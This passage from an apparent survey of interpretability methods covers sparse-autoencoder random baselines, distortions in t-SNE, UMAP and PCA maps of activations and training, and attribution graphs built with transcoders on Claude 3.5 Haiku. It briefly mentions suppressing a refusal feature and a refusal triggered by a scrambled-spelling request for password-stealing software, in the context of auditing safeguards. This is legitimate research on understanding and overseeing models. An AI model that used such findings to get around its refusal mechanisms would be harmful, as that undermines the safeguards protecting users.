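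The frozen decoder's directions were also somewhat related to the model, because in the version shown, Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. With completely random directions, the frozen decoder scored 0.669 on single-feature probing.

### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder is the baseline that comes closest to the trained autoencoder on editing, but training could still move every one of its directions a long way towards a true feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within the permitted range of any random starting direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, and infer that the decoder could hardly have aligned with true features. The calculation only rules out a close match. In 2,304 dimensions, a starting direction r and a true feature f are almost certainly close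 to right angles. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f therefore has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with r, which the constraint permits, and about 0.6 with f. Two unrelated directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a true feature, and with that limit the editing score fell only to 0.681.

The frozen decoder has a different problem as a model of randomness. Training could still adjust the encoder, and the top examples on a feature page depend on it. A readable page from this baseline shows that a page can be readable without a meaningful decoder direction, but the feature may still have learned to respond to something real. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30% of BatchTopK features had label scores above 0.7. Some readable features are expected even then, because Bolukbasi and colleagues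 found that random directions in a trained BERT look as meaningful as its neurons.

The experiments show that the scores don't prove a feature is real, but they don't show that any particular feature is an artefact. Suppose 90% of real features and 87% of artefacts pass a label test, and someone thinks a feature is equally likely to be either. A pass raises the chance that it is real from 50% to only about 51%. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and Heap and colleagues likewise do not claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

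Retraining the autoencoder may help identify features worth a closer look. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that in short training runs, the similarity between dictionaries from different random seeds stayed within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries, even when reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving. Other autoencoders are much more stable. Shi and colleagues cite a pair of small dictionaries in which 94% of the features in one had a fairly close match in the other. They also describe a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the features that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. A feature that reappears could still reflect the data rather than anything the network learned, so retraining doesn't replace a comparison with a random network.

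### Evidence from interventions

The best reply from people who use sparse autoencoders is that changing their features has specific effects that changing random features does not. Makelov and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They limited each edit to a few features, because an edit to many features could succeed even if the features were random. Autoencoders trained on this kind of sentence did much better than autoencoders with frozen random decoders. But autoencoders trained on general text, which are closer to those behind most feature pages, did only about as well as those with frozen decoders. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their autoencoders thoroughly, so better training might have changed this result.

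SHIFT, an experiment published by Marks and colleagues in 2025 and summarised by Shi and colleagues, tested whether people can use the features to correct a model. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise professions from text, using data in which gender always matched profession. A person then inspected the 67 features that seemed to matter to the classifier and switched off the 55 that looked irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, whereas switching off 55 randomly chosen features left it at 24.4%. With Gemma-2-2B, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 18.2% to 50.0%, compared with 18.0% when the features were chosen randomly.

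The person's choices did so much better than random ones that the interpretations must have contained useful information. However, the person knew about the task and the false cue, and the random choices came from the same trained autoencoder. Answering Korznikov and colleagues directly would require repeating the experiment with a frozen decoder to see whether its readable features were equally useful.

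Single features can have large effects in current practice too. Shi and colleagues report a test from Anthropic's circuits update of November 2025, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added harmful intent to the prompts, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Suppressing one feature associated with refusal raised it to 93%. The researchers did not systematically test what else the suppression changed.

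Broader comparisons have been less favourable. In a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues also review, steering a model with autoencoder features scored 0.165 out of 2, compared with 0.894 for prompting it. Much of the poor result seems to have come from choosing features by their automatic labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to describe and select the features instead, steering came close to a standard fine-tuning method, though it still did worse than prompting.

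## Two-dimensional maps of activations and training

BERT's last layer turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and even a small digit classifier may use 64 for each image. To see how a layer arranges thousands of inputs, researchers treat each list of numbers as a point in a space with that many dimensions, then plot the points in two. Viewers assume that nearby points are inputs the network treats alike and that empty areas are boundaries between groups, as in the map of BERT sentences, where different datasets form separate clusters. Researchers also plot training this way, with one point for the network's weights after each step. But unless the points happen to lie on a flat surface, a two-dimensional map must distort some of the distances between them.

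### What each method keeps

In principal component analysis (PCA), the first component is the direction in which the points have the greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A PCA map plots each point's position along the first two components, and the map's explained variance is the share of the total variance that these two account for. Two points are never farther apart on the map than in the original data, but they can be much closer or even land on the same spot. In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) scattered points over five sides of a cube, and in the PCA map four of the sides collapsed into lines around the fifth.

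t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which dates from 2008, gives up most distances in order to keep each point near its closest neighbours. It first turns the distances from point i into shares of similarity:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum covers every point except i. Each point has its own width σᵢ, which t-SNE sets so that the similarity covers roughly a chosen number of neighbours. This number is the perplexity, and typical values are between 5 and 50. Averaging p(j|i) and p(i|j) and dividing by the number of points gives pᵢⱼ. For positions yᵢ and yⱼ on the page, the similarity is

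qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹,

with a sum over all pairs. t-SNE then moves the points around to make Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ) as small as possible. The penalty is large when close neighbours end up far apart, and much smaller when distant points end up close together.

UMAP, from 2018, links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and tries to position the points on the page so that they reproduce those links. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) classes t-SNE and UMAP as local methods and contrasts them with PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to match all the distances between points.

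### Sizes, distances and gaps

The size of a cluster on a t-SNE map may mean nothing because of how t-SNE calculates similarities. Suppose one cluster is ten times as spread out as another, and the two are far apart. The widths σᵢ in the first cluster will also be ten times as large, so the factor of ten cancels and both clusters have the same similarities. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows two such clusters coming out about the same size on the map.

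Distances between clusters in a t-SNE map are unreliable because similarity falls so quickly with distance that it is close to zero for both far and very far points. At a distance of 10 widths, the numerator of p(j|i) is about 10⁻²². Wattenberg and colleagues made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities, the clusters looked equally spaced. A perplexity of 50 showed the spacing well, but with 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried did.

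t-SNE also widens gaps, because it measures similarity differently in the original space and on the page. Leaving out the sums and setting σ to 1, a neighbour at distance 1 has a similarity of 0.61 and one at distance 3 has 0.011. To get the same values on the page, the points have to be 0.8 and 9.4 apart, so a neighbour three times as far away ends up nearly twelve times as far away. This is deliberate, since it relieves crowding on the page, but a viewer may take the wide gap for a sharp boundary.

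Some gaps correspond to nothing in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points at random from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions. With a perplexity of 2, the map showed dramatic clusters, and someone adjusting the perplexity to bring out structure could easily have accepted them. With a perplexity of 30, the points looked suspiciously evenly spaced, but this was correct, because random points in such a cloud are all nearly the same distance apart.

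### Different data with the same map

Comparing several perplexities helps with random clumps, but it can't show how strong a cluster is. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that strongly and weakly clustered datasets can have exactly the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within each of two clusters and 9 between them. Adding 99 to all of them multiplies the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−99/2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the map stays the same. But points in different clusters go from being three times as far apart as points in the same cluster to only 4% farther apart (about 10.4 versus 10).

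Such data are plausible, because independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring this added amount can be useful. So the map may correctly show two groups, even though it can't show how distinct they are. Bergam and colleagues also built a weakly clustered impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the two datasets' t-SNE maps were almost indistinguishable. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both, though in different positions. The match is no longer exact when PCA is applied before t-SNE, as analysts often do, but clusters of very different strength can still produce similar maps.

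Adding a small number of points can also spoil a map. Bergam and colleagues mapped the representations that RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, produced for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points designed to disrupt the articles' neighbourhoods roughly halved the silhouette score, which measures how well the map separates the topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers, however, left the clusters intact.

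### Training compared with a random walk

PCA doesn't inflate gaps as t-SNE does, but PCA maps of training can also mislead. The weights of a network with 25 million parameters are a point in 25 million dimensions, and training moves that point along a path. On a PCA map the path often looks smooth, with most of the variance on two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that a path made of random steps looks much the same, so a smooth path on the map isn't good evidence that training follows a simple route.

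A random walk starts at zero and adds an independent step each time. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance between two positions then depends only on the number of steps between them. After 100 steps of length 1, for example, the walk is about 10 from its start. Every such walk therefore has nearly the same shape, apart from its orientation, and nearly the same PCA map.

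For a long walk of n steps, the position on component k after t steps is proportional to

(1/k) cos(πkt/n),

and the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). The first component gets 6/π², or about 61%, and the second about 15%. Together they explain 76% of the variance, even when the walk favours no direction at all.

With θ = πt/n, the first two coordinates are x = cos θ and y = ½ cos 2θ, up to a common scale. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, every point lies on the parabola y = x² − ½. Other pairs of components give other Lissajous curves, the figures made by plotting two regular oscillations against each other. The parabola turns halfway through the walk, although nothing special happens there. On a map of training, a viewer might well take this turn for the moment when the network changed its approach.

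Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the formulas closely. They then recorded the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier, over stretches of 1,500 training steps. The maps from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. Training was not random, since the classifier ended up labelling 71% of the validation photographs correctly, but the shape of the path didn't show this. The first component did account for a larger share of the variance than in the random walk, especially near the end of training, which suggests that the weights kept moving in a consistent direction.

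The random walk is a null model, showing what the picture would look like without the supposed structure. Since the walk also produces a smooth curve with high explained variance, neither feature is evidence of structure in training. The first component explains more of the variance in the training path than in the walk, which is some evidence of structure. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of compressing text into a few tokens, uses a stricter null model, a walk with the same step lengths as the real path but in random order and random directions. For small models, such a walk could account for much of the path's apparent simplicity.

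Independent evidence can also show whether a turn is real. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used PCA to map the outputs of small transformers as they learned regression problems. Some paths first bent towards a general method, then turned towards one that worked only for the problems in the training data. Carroll and colleagues warn that a turn like this could be a Lissajous artefact, and they trust it only because the error on new problems, measured separately, fell and then rose again at the same point in training.

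### Maps used for the wrong question

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They consider both methods suitable for finding neighbours and clusters, but not for comparing cluster densities, comparing distances between clusters or judging how well classes separate. Many papers used them for these purposes anyway, and researchers often map a classifier's activations to judge how well classes separate. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. In interviews, three of 12 researchers said they used UMAP because they feared reviewers would criticise an alternative. About half of the papers that used PCA or MDS also applied them to unsuitable tasks, so switching to those methods does not by itself prevent misuse.

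Jeon and colleagues also recommend t-SNE and UMAP for spotting outliers, largely because people did well at this task in a user study. Bergam and colleagues call t-SNE the wrong tool for the task. In their data on 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with everyone else, while PCA kept most of them separate. The two research teams may mean different things by "outlier". A point can lie outside every cluster on the map without being far from the other points in the original space, and t-SNE can hide a point that is far away in that space.

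Biologists have had a similar argument about maps of single cells, in which each point is a cell, placed according to the activity of its genes. A 2023 study by Chari and Pachter, cited by Bergam and colleagues, found that t-SNE and UMAP often misrepresented neighbours and clusters in such data. In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) accepts UMAP as a powerful way to explore data but objects to its routine use in publications. The distinction matters because scientists frequently use these maps to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore, as *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found.

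### Measuring the distortion

One safeguard is to publish a measure of distortion with the map. Stress compares all the distances on the map with the originals, and trustworthiness falls when points that weren't neighbours in the original data become neighbours on the map. Both can miss false gaps. Ros and colleagues scattered 2,000 points at random over a flat plane. PCA reproduced the plane perfectly and t-SNE broke it into clumps, but the two maps had nearly the same scores on both measures.

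Their own measure, the Gap Index, divides the map into triangles with data points at the corners. If aᵢ is a triangle's share of the total area on the map, and bᵢ is the share of the triangle with the same corners in the original space, the index is

Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ).

It is 0 if no share has changed. For two triangles with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 on the map but 0.4 and 0.6 originally, it is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57.

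Ros and colleagues applied the index to the last hidden layer of a 99% accurate digit classifier. The t-SNE map showed ten neat clusters, all about equally compact, and scored 0.81, while an MDS map scored 0.63. Colouring the triangles showed that the 1s were more tightly packed in the network than on the t-SNE map, and the 5s more spread out. It also showed that the 4s and 9s were closer together than they looked. But in a space with many dimensions, all the original triangles can have similar areas, and the index then mostly reflects how densely the map packs its points. The index also does not detect a uniform stretch of the whole map in one direction.

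Other methods score each point separately. *FADEx* (2026) gives a point a score below 1 if the map shrinks the point's neighbourhood and above 1 if the map expands it.

Researchers can also look for clusters without drawing a map first. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) joins activations that lie within some distance of each other in the full space and records how the groups merge as that distance grows. For points at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, the first two merge at a distance of 1 and the third joins them at 4. A group that stays separate over a wide range of distances can't be an artefact of flattening, though the result still depends on the distance measure.

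### From a map to a test

The best defence of these maps is that they suggest hypotheses that researchers can then test in the full space. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) did this for a small transformer with 16 attention heads. For each token in its context, they calculated 16 numbers, one per head, which estimate how changes to that head's weights relate to the prediction of the token. They mapped these numbers with UMAP at four stages of training. Spaces and line breaks separated from the other tokens and later formed a "fin". Tokens further out along the fin tended to follow longer runs of spaces, which suggested that the model had learned to count spaces.

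The averages of the original 16 numbers, calculated without UMAP, also changed with the length of the run of spaces. The separate cluster remained when the researchers raised UMAP's number of neighbours from 45 to 125, and models from three other training runs gave similar maps. The fin is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of UMAP. It is less certain that the model counts spaces, because the researchers can't yet fully explain the mechanism, and the 16 numbers measure how changes in the weights and predictions vary together. A direct test would change only the number of spaces in the text, then switch off the heads that respond most and measure whether the predictions still depend on that number.

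## Attribution graphs of a large language model

A map of activations can suggest that a model counts spaces, but it doesn't show how the count would affect a prediction. An attribution graph is meant to show such steps for a single prompt, using a diagram of the active features with arrows for their estimated influence on each other and on the next token. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the current method and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The arrows describe a replacement model, a more readable approximation of the original. A graph can therefore mislead by leaving out part of the computation, as other partial views do, and also by including steps that the original model doesn't take.

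### Replacing the MLP layers

MLP layers are hard to trace through because they are non-linear, so the effect of one feature on a later one depends on what else is active. A sparse autoencoder does not solve this problem, because it only reconstructs a layer's activations. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) studies transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using a few active features. Researchers can then trace influence through those features instead of through the MLP itself.

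Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. If xₖ stands for the activations at layer k, the features there have activations

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ),

and the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ,

where Eₖ is the encoder at layer k and Dₖ,ℓ is the decoder from layer k to layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared error over all layers plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the largest had 30 million features, about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

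When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the 10-million-feature transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since they included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on different prompts, so the figures aren't comparable. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator and got pictures with the right composition but different textures and small objects.

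A model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a single output, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention weights, and the factors that rescale activations between layers, at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. At every token position and layer, they also add an error term equal to the MLP's output minus the transcoder's prediction. If the MLP produced 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, the error term is 2. All activations and outputs then match the original exactly. As Shi and colleagues explain, this match is no evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the error terms correct everything it gets wrong.

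With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another's input is linear. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the value

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the combined weight of all the routes from s to t that bypass other features. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input before the activation threshold. For example, arrows of 1.0 and −0.6 from two features and 0.4 from an error term give a total of 0.8.

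Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the last step is to prune the graph. The algorithm ignores the arrows' signs and converts their weights into shares, here 50%, 30% and 20%. It calculates each node's influence by multiplying the shares along each path from that node to the output and adding the products. By default it keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the arrows that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500.

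### How the 18-layer model completed an acronym

One published graph explains how the 18-layer model continued "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three main paths start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for "Digital" activate features that promote acronyms with D in the first of the three remaining positions. Features for "Analytics" do the same for A in the second position, and both paths feed a group of features labelled "say DA_". Together with features on the "Group" path, these activate "say DAG", which raises the score of the output "DAG". Other features respond to being inside an acronym that already has its N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph does not cover.

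Each box in this diagram is a set of features that the researchers grouped by hand. For instance, three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers combined them into one box. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the manual work.

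The labels on the boxes are also human interpretations, and they can be wrong even for simple tasks. For sums of two numbers below 100, the researchers could plot a feature's response to all 10,000 possible problems. The plots revealed numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on dataset examples. They had labelled one feature as a detector of sums ending in 5, but it responded specifically to a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. Researchers cannot check a feature labelled "harmful request" against every possible input in this way.

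To test the acronym graph, the researchers went back to the original model and replaced the activations of one group of features at a time with their negatives. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", which matched the arrows in the graph. Suppressing the second-place A had only a minor effect on the output at this strength, and a clear effect only at five times the strength. The researchers attributed this partly to the group having a single feature, while the group for D had six.

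### How much the error terms hide

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that one can trace back through features to the words of the prompt. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct inputs that does not come from error terms, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

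Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 0.67. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit for a feature even when half of that feature's causes are unknown.

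Using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. So 39% of the influence on the output starts at error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of features, had almost the same completeness (0.78) but a replacement score of 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of the lower score. In one comparison, the average path was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If 90% of the input at every step comes from known sources, 81% of the influence can be traced through two steps and 66% through four.

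Pruning hides more. The table gives the figures for a similar prompt about an "International Advanced Security Group", counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in the paper show even less, because the researchers include only the parts they find most interesting. They chose not to measure how much of the output these parts explain, because the selections omit necessary but dull features, such as one for "this is a math problem". Readers therefore have no measure of how much a diagram leaves out.

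The part missing from a graph can also be the part that matters most. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, with the request's capitals and spelling scrambled, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Auditors investigating attempts to get round a model's safeguards would often be studying unusual prompts like this one.

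### Perturbing the original model

Both scores are calculated within the replacement model, so high completeness does not show that the arrows are right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore removed features one at a time in the original model, on 20 prompts, and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between this effect and the influence in the graph averaged 0.72. The comparison ignored signs, so it doesn't show whether the graph correctly distinguished promotion from suppression.

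Part of that agreement may also be automatic. The researchers point out that, with attention fixed, an experiment is "nearly forced" to confirm a direct arrow, because the arrow measures a linear effect along the same fixed weights. If a graph has arrows from A to B and from B to C, suppressing A will weaken B almost by construction, so the meaningful test is whether C changes too.

A stricter test perturbed the original and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes in their activations. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, if the replacement model's activations move by (1, 0), the original's might move by (0.8, 0.6). The paper's appendix puts the similarity at 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and kind of perturbation. Over further layers, the errors compounded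 significantly, especially in the size of the changes. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they did slightly worse at matching the direction of the changes and more clearly worse at matching their size.

The case studies look more successful than this partly because their tests were less demanding. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features, checked only the direction of the effect, and reported the range of layers where it was largest. The experiments support the broad outline of the acronym graph but not the strength of each arrow, and long chains of arrows need to be tested separately.

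### Two prompts decided by attention

Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention weights to make the arrows linear. A graph can therefore show what information moved between words but not why the model attended to those words, which is the most serious omission they describe.

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku correctly continued with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong arrows from "Sally" features on the earlier word to the output "Sally". These arrows are accurate but explain very little, because they don't show how the model found that word among all the others. To find it, the model had to match the second "Aunt" with the first and identify the word that followed.

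A multiple-choice question caused the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answered B. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on the words after "(B)". It does not show how the model chose 1945, and a graph for a random guess of B could look much the same. Even a perfect transcoder, which would leave no error terms, would omit the choice, because the fixed attention weights already contain it.

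### What the attention extension added

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, repaired much of this. Before the softmax, the attention score between two positions is a product of their activations. If the activations at the attending position are a sum of feature vectors fᵢ, and those at the attended position are a sum of feature vectors gⱼ, then the score is

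Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢᵀ W gⱼ,

where W combines the head's query and key weights. (The full version has extra terms for constants and reconstruction errors.) Each term belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that contributed most. They also calculate how much each attention head contributed to each arrow.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the text responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by copying information to it from the first "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from "Sally" in the relevant heads, Haiku predicted common aunts' names instead.

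For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on the words of option B. Suppressing this feature there and adding it to A or C changed Haiku's answer. The extension thus showed what the heads attended to, but not how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other words.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used the same method on the 129 two-choice questions that Haiku often got wrong when the prompt expressed harmful intent. Features for harm interacted with a refusal feature to reduce attention to the correct answer. This would explain why suppressing that feature alone restored most of the accuracy.

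The extension has drawbacks. A feature can influence another several layers later through a huge number of sequences of attention heads, so Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on every layer and drew arrows only between neighbouring layers. As a result, the arrows through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. The method also explains attention scores one position at a time, although the attention a position gets depends on the other positions' scores too. If there are only two positions, one that scores 5 gets 98% of the attention when the other scores 1, but 73% when the other scores 4. Researchers still have to search by hand for whatever kept the other score low.

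The experiments on "Aunt Sally" also raise a doubt about the earlier tests. Kamath and colleagues had to change 3% to 10% of all heads to alter the answer, but fewer than half as many when they fixed the other heads' attention. They think that when one head stops attending to a word, later heads compensate. The perturbation tests of the original graphs kept attention fixed, so they could not detect such compensation.

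### Features that stay inactive

A graph shows only active features, but a feature can matter because something switched it off. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for well-known people suppress. Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets an input of +2 from any question and −3 from a famous name. For a question about Michael Jordan's sport, the total is −1, so the feature is inactive and does not appear in the graph. A viewer can see why the model produced "basketball" but not why it answered at all, which someone investigating invented answers would want to know.

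The researchers looked for the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name such as Michael Jordan and one with an unknown name such as Michael Batkin, and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works if someone already suspects what to compare. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any given prompt, and there is no general way to pick out the few that nearly became active.

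### The same output by a different route

The failures described so far are omissions, but a graph can also contain false steps, because a transcoder can calculate the right output in a way the original model does not. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example in which a model outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. A single repeated point, with a 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data. The original model had memorised nothing, but the transcoder learned a special feature for that point because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

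The special feature gives the same outputs as the model on the repeated point, but through a different mechanism. Suppose the feature adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs. For (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first input rises to 1.1, the model gives (1.1, 1, 1) but the special feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). A graph for this point would falsely show each output depending on all three inputs. Olah found that training the transcoder to match the model's gradients as well as its outputs removed the special feature. He does not expect a perfect gradient match to be desirable in real models, where superposition probably blurs the gradients.

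*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper by researchers outside Anthropic, argues that cross-layer transcoders have a further incentive to take shortcuts. Its example is a two-layer network with hand-set weights and four inputs, a to d, each +1 or −1. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second checks whether both are true. Removing the second-layer unit destroys the answer, so the network does use the second step. The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output but had no active features in the second layer. Instead, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer found both steps.

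The sparsity penalty helps explain the shortcut, because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors that a feature writes to different layers. Concatenating four vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √4 = 2, so a feature that writes to four layers receives a smaller penalty than four features that write to one layer each, whose lengths total 4. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in each layer. This also makes the replacement scores harder to interpret, since some of the shorter paths that raised them may skip real steps.

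Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the risk. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced it to a few early features. The simpler graph is easier to read, but it is unfaithful if the original model uses that chain.

The two designs support different explanations of how a real model, Gemma-2-2B, completes a phrase from the MIT software licence with "sell". The graph from separate transcoders has general features for lists of present-tense verbs, helped by some memorisation. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder looks like memorisation alone. Suppressing the verb features made the model predict "selling" in the real licence and favour forms such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented one, which suggests that the general features play a part. But the true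 mechanism is unknown, and the researchers concede that the cross-layer transcoder could be right. One reader objected that a different internal route matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the researchers had not tested in the toy network.

Agreement on outputs is not enough to settle such disputes. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* cites its 98.7% agreement to rule out a poor transcoder as the reason certain circuits were missing from the smallest model. The two-layer network is a counterexample because it combines perfect agreement with a missing step.

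### Neurons in place of transcoders

A transcoder may learn a mechanism that the original model doesn't use, so one alternative is to draw the graph from the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons gave worse results, but Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a simple linear correction for the output. This gave next-token probabilities closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

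Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features were nearly copies of single neurons. These near-copies accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that only the copies correspond reliably to something in the original model, since the other features matched its gradients poorly and changed more between training runs. But they also report that, in a dictionary of a million features, about 22,000 had a close match in another training run, and only 10,500 of those were copies of neurons. The other 11,500 or so also reappeared, though they were rarely active.

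Neurons have weaknesses too. Graphs built from them had lower replacement scores than graphs built from some of the transcoders. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. The study comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, so it is not independent, though its results count against a method that Anthropic promoted.

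Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can therefore study most neurons directly. He reports that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a vision model with newer architectural features. But ease of interpretation is weak evidence by itself, since random directions in BERT also seemed easy to interpret.

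### Anthropic's change of priorities

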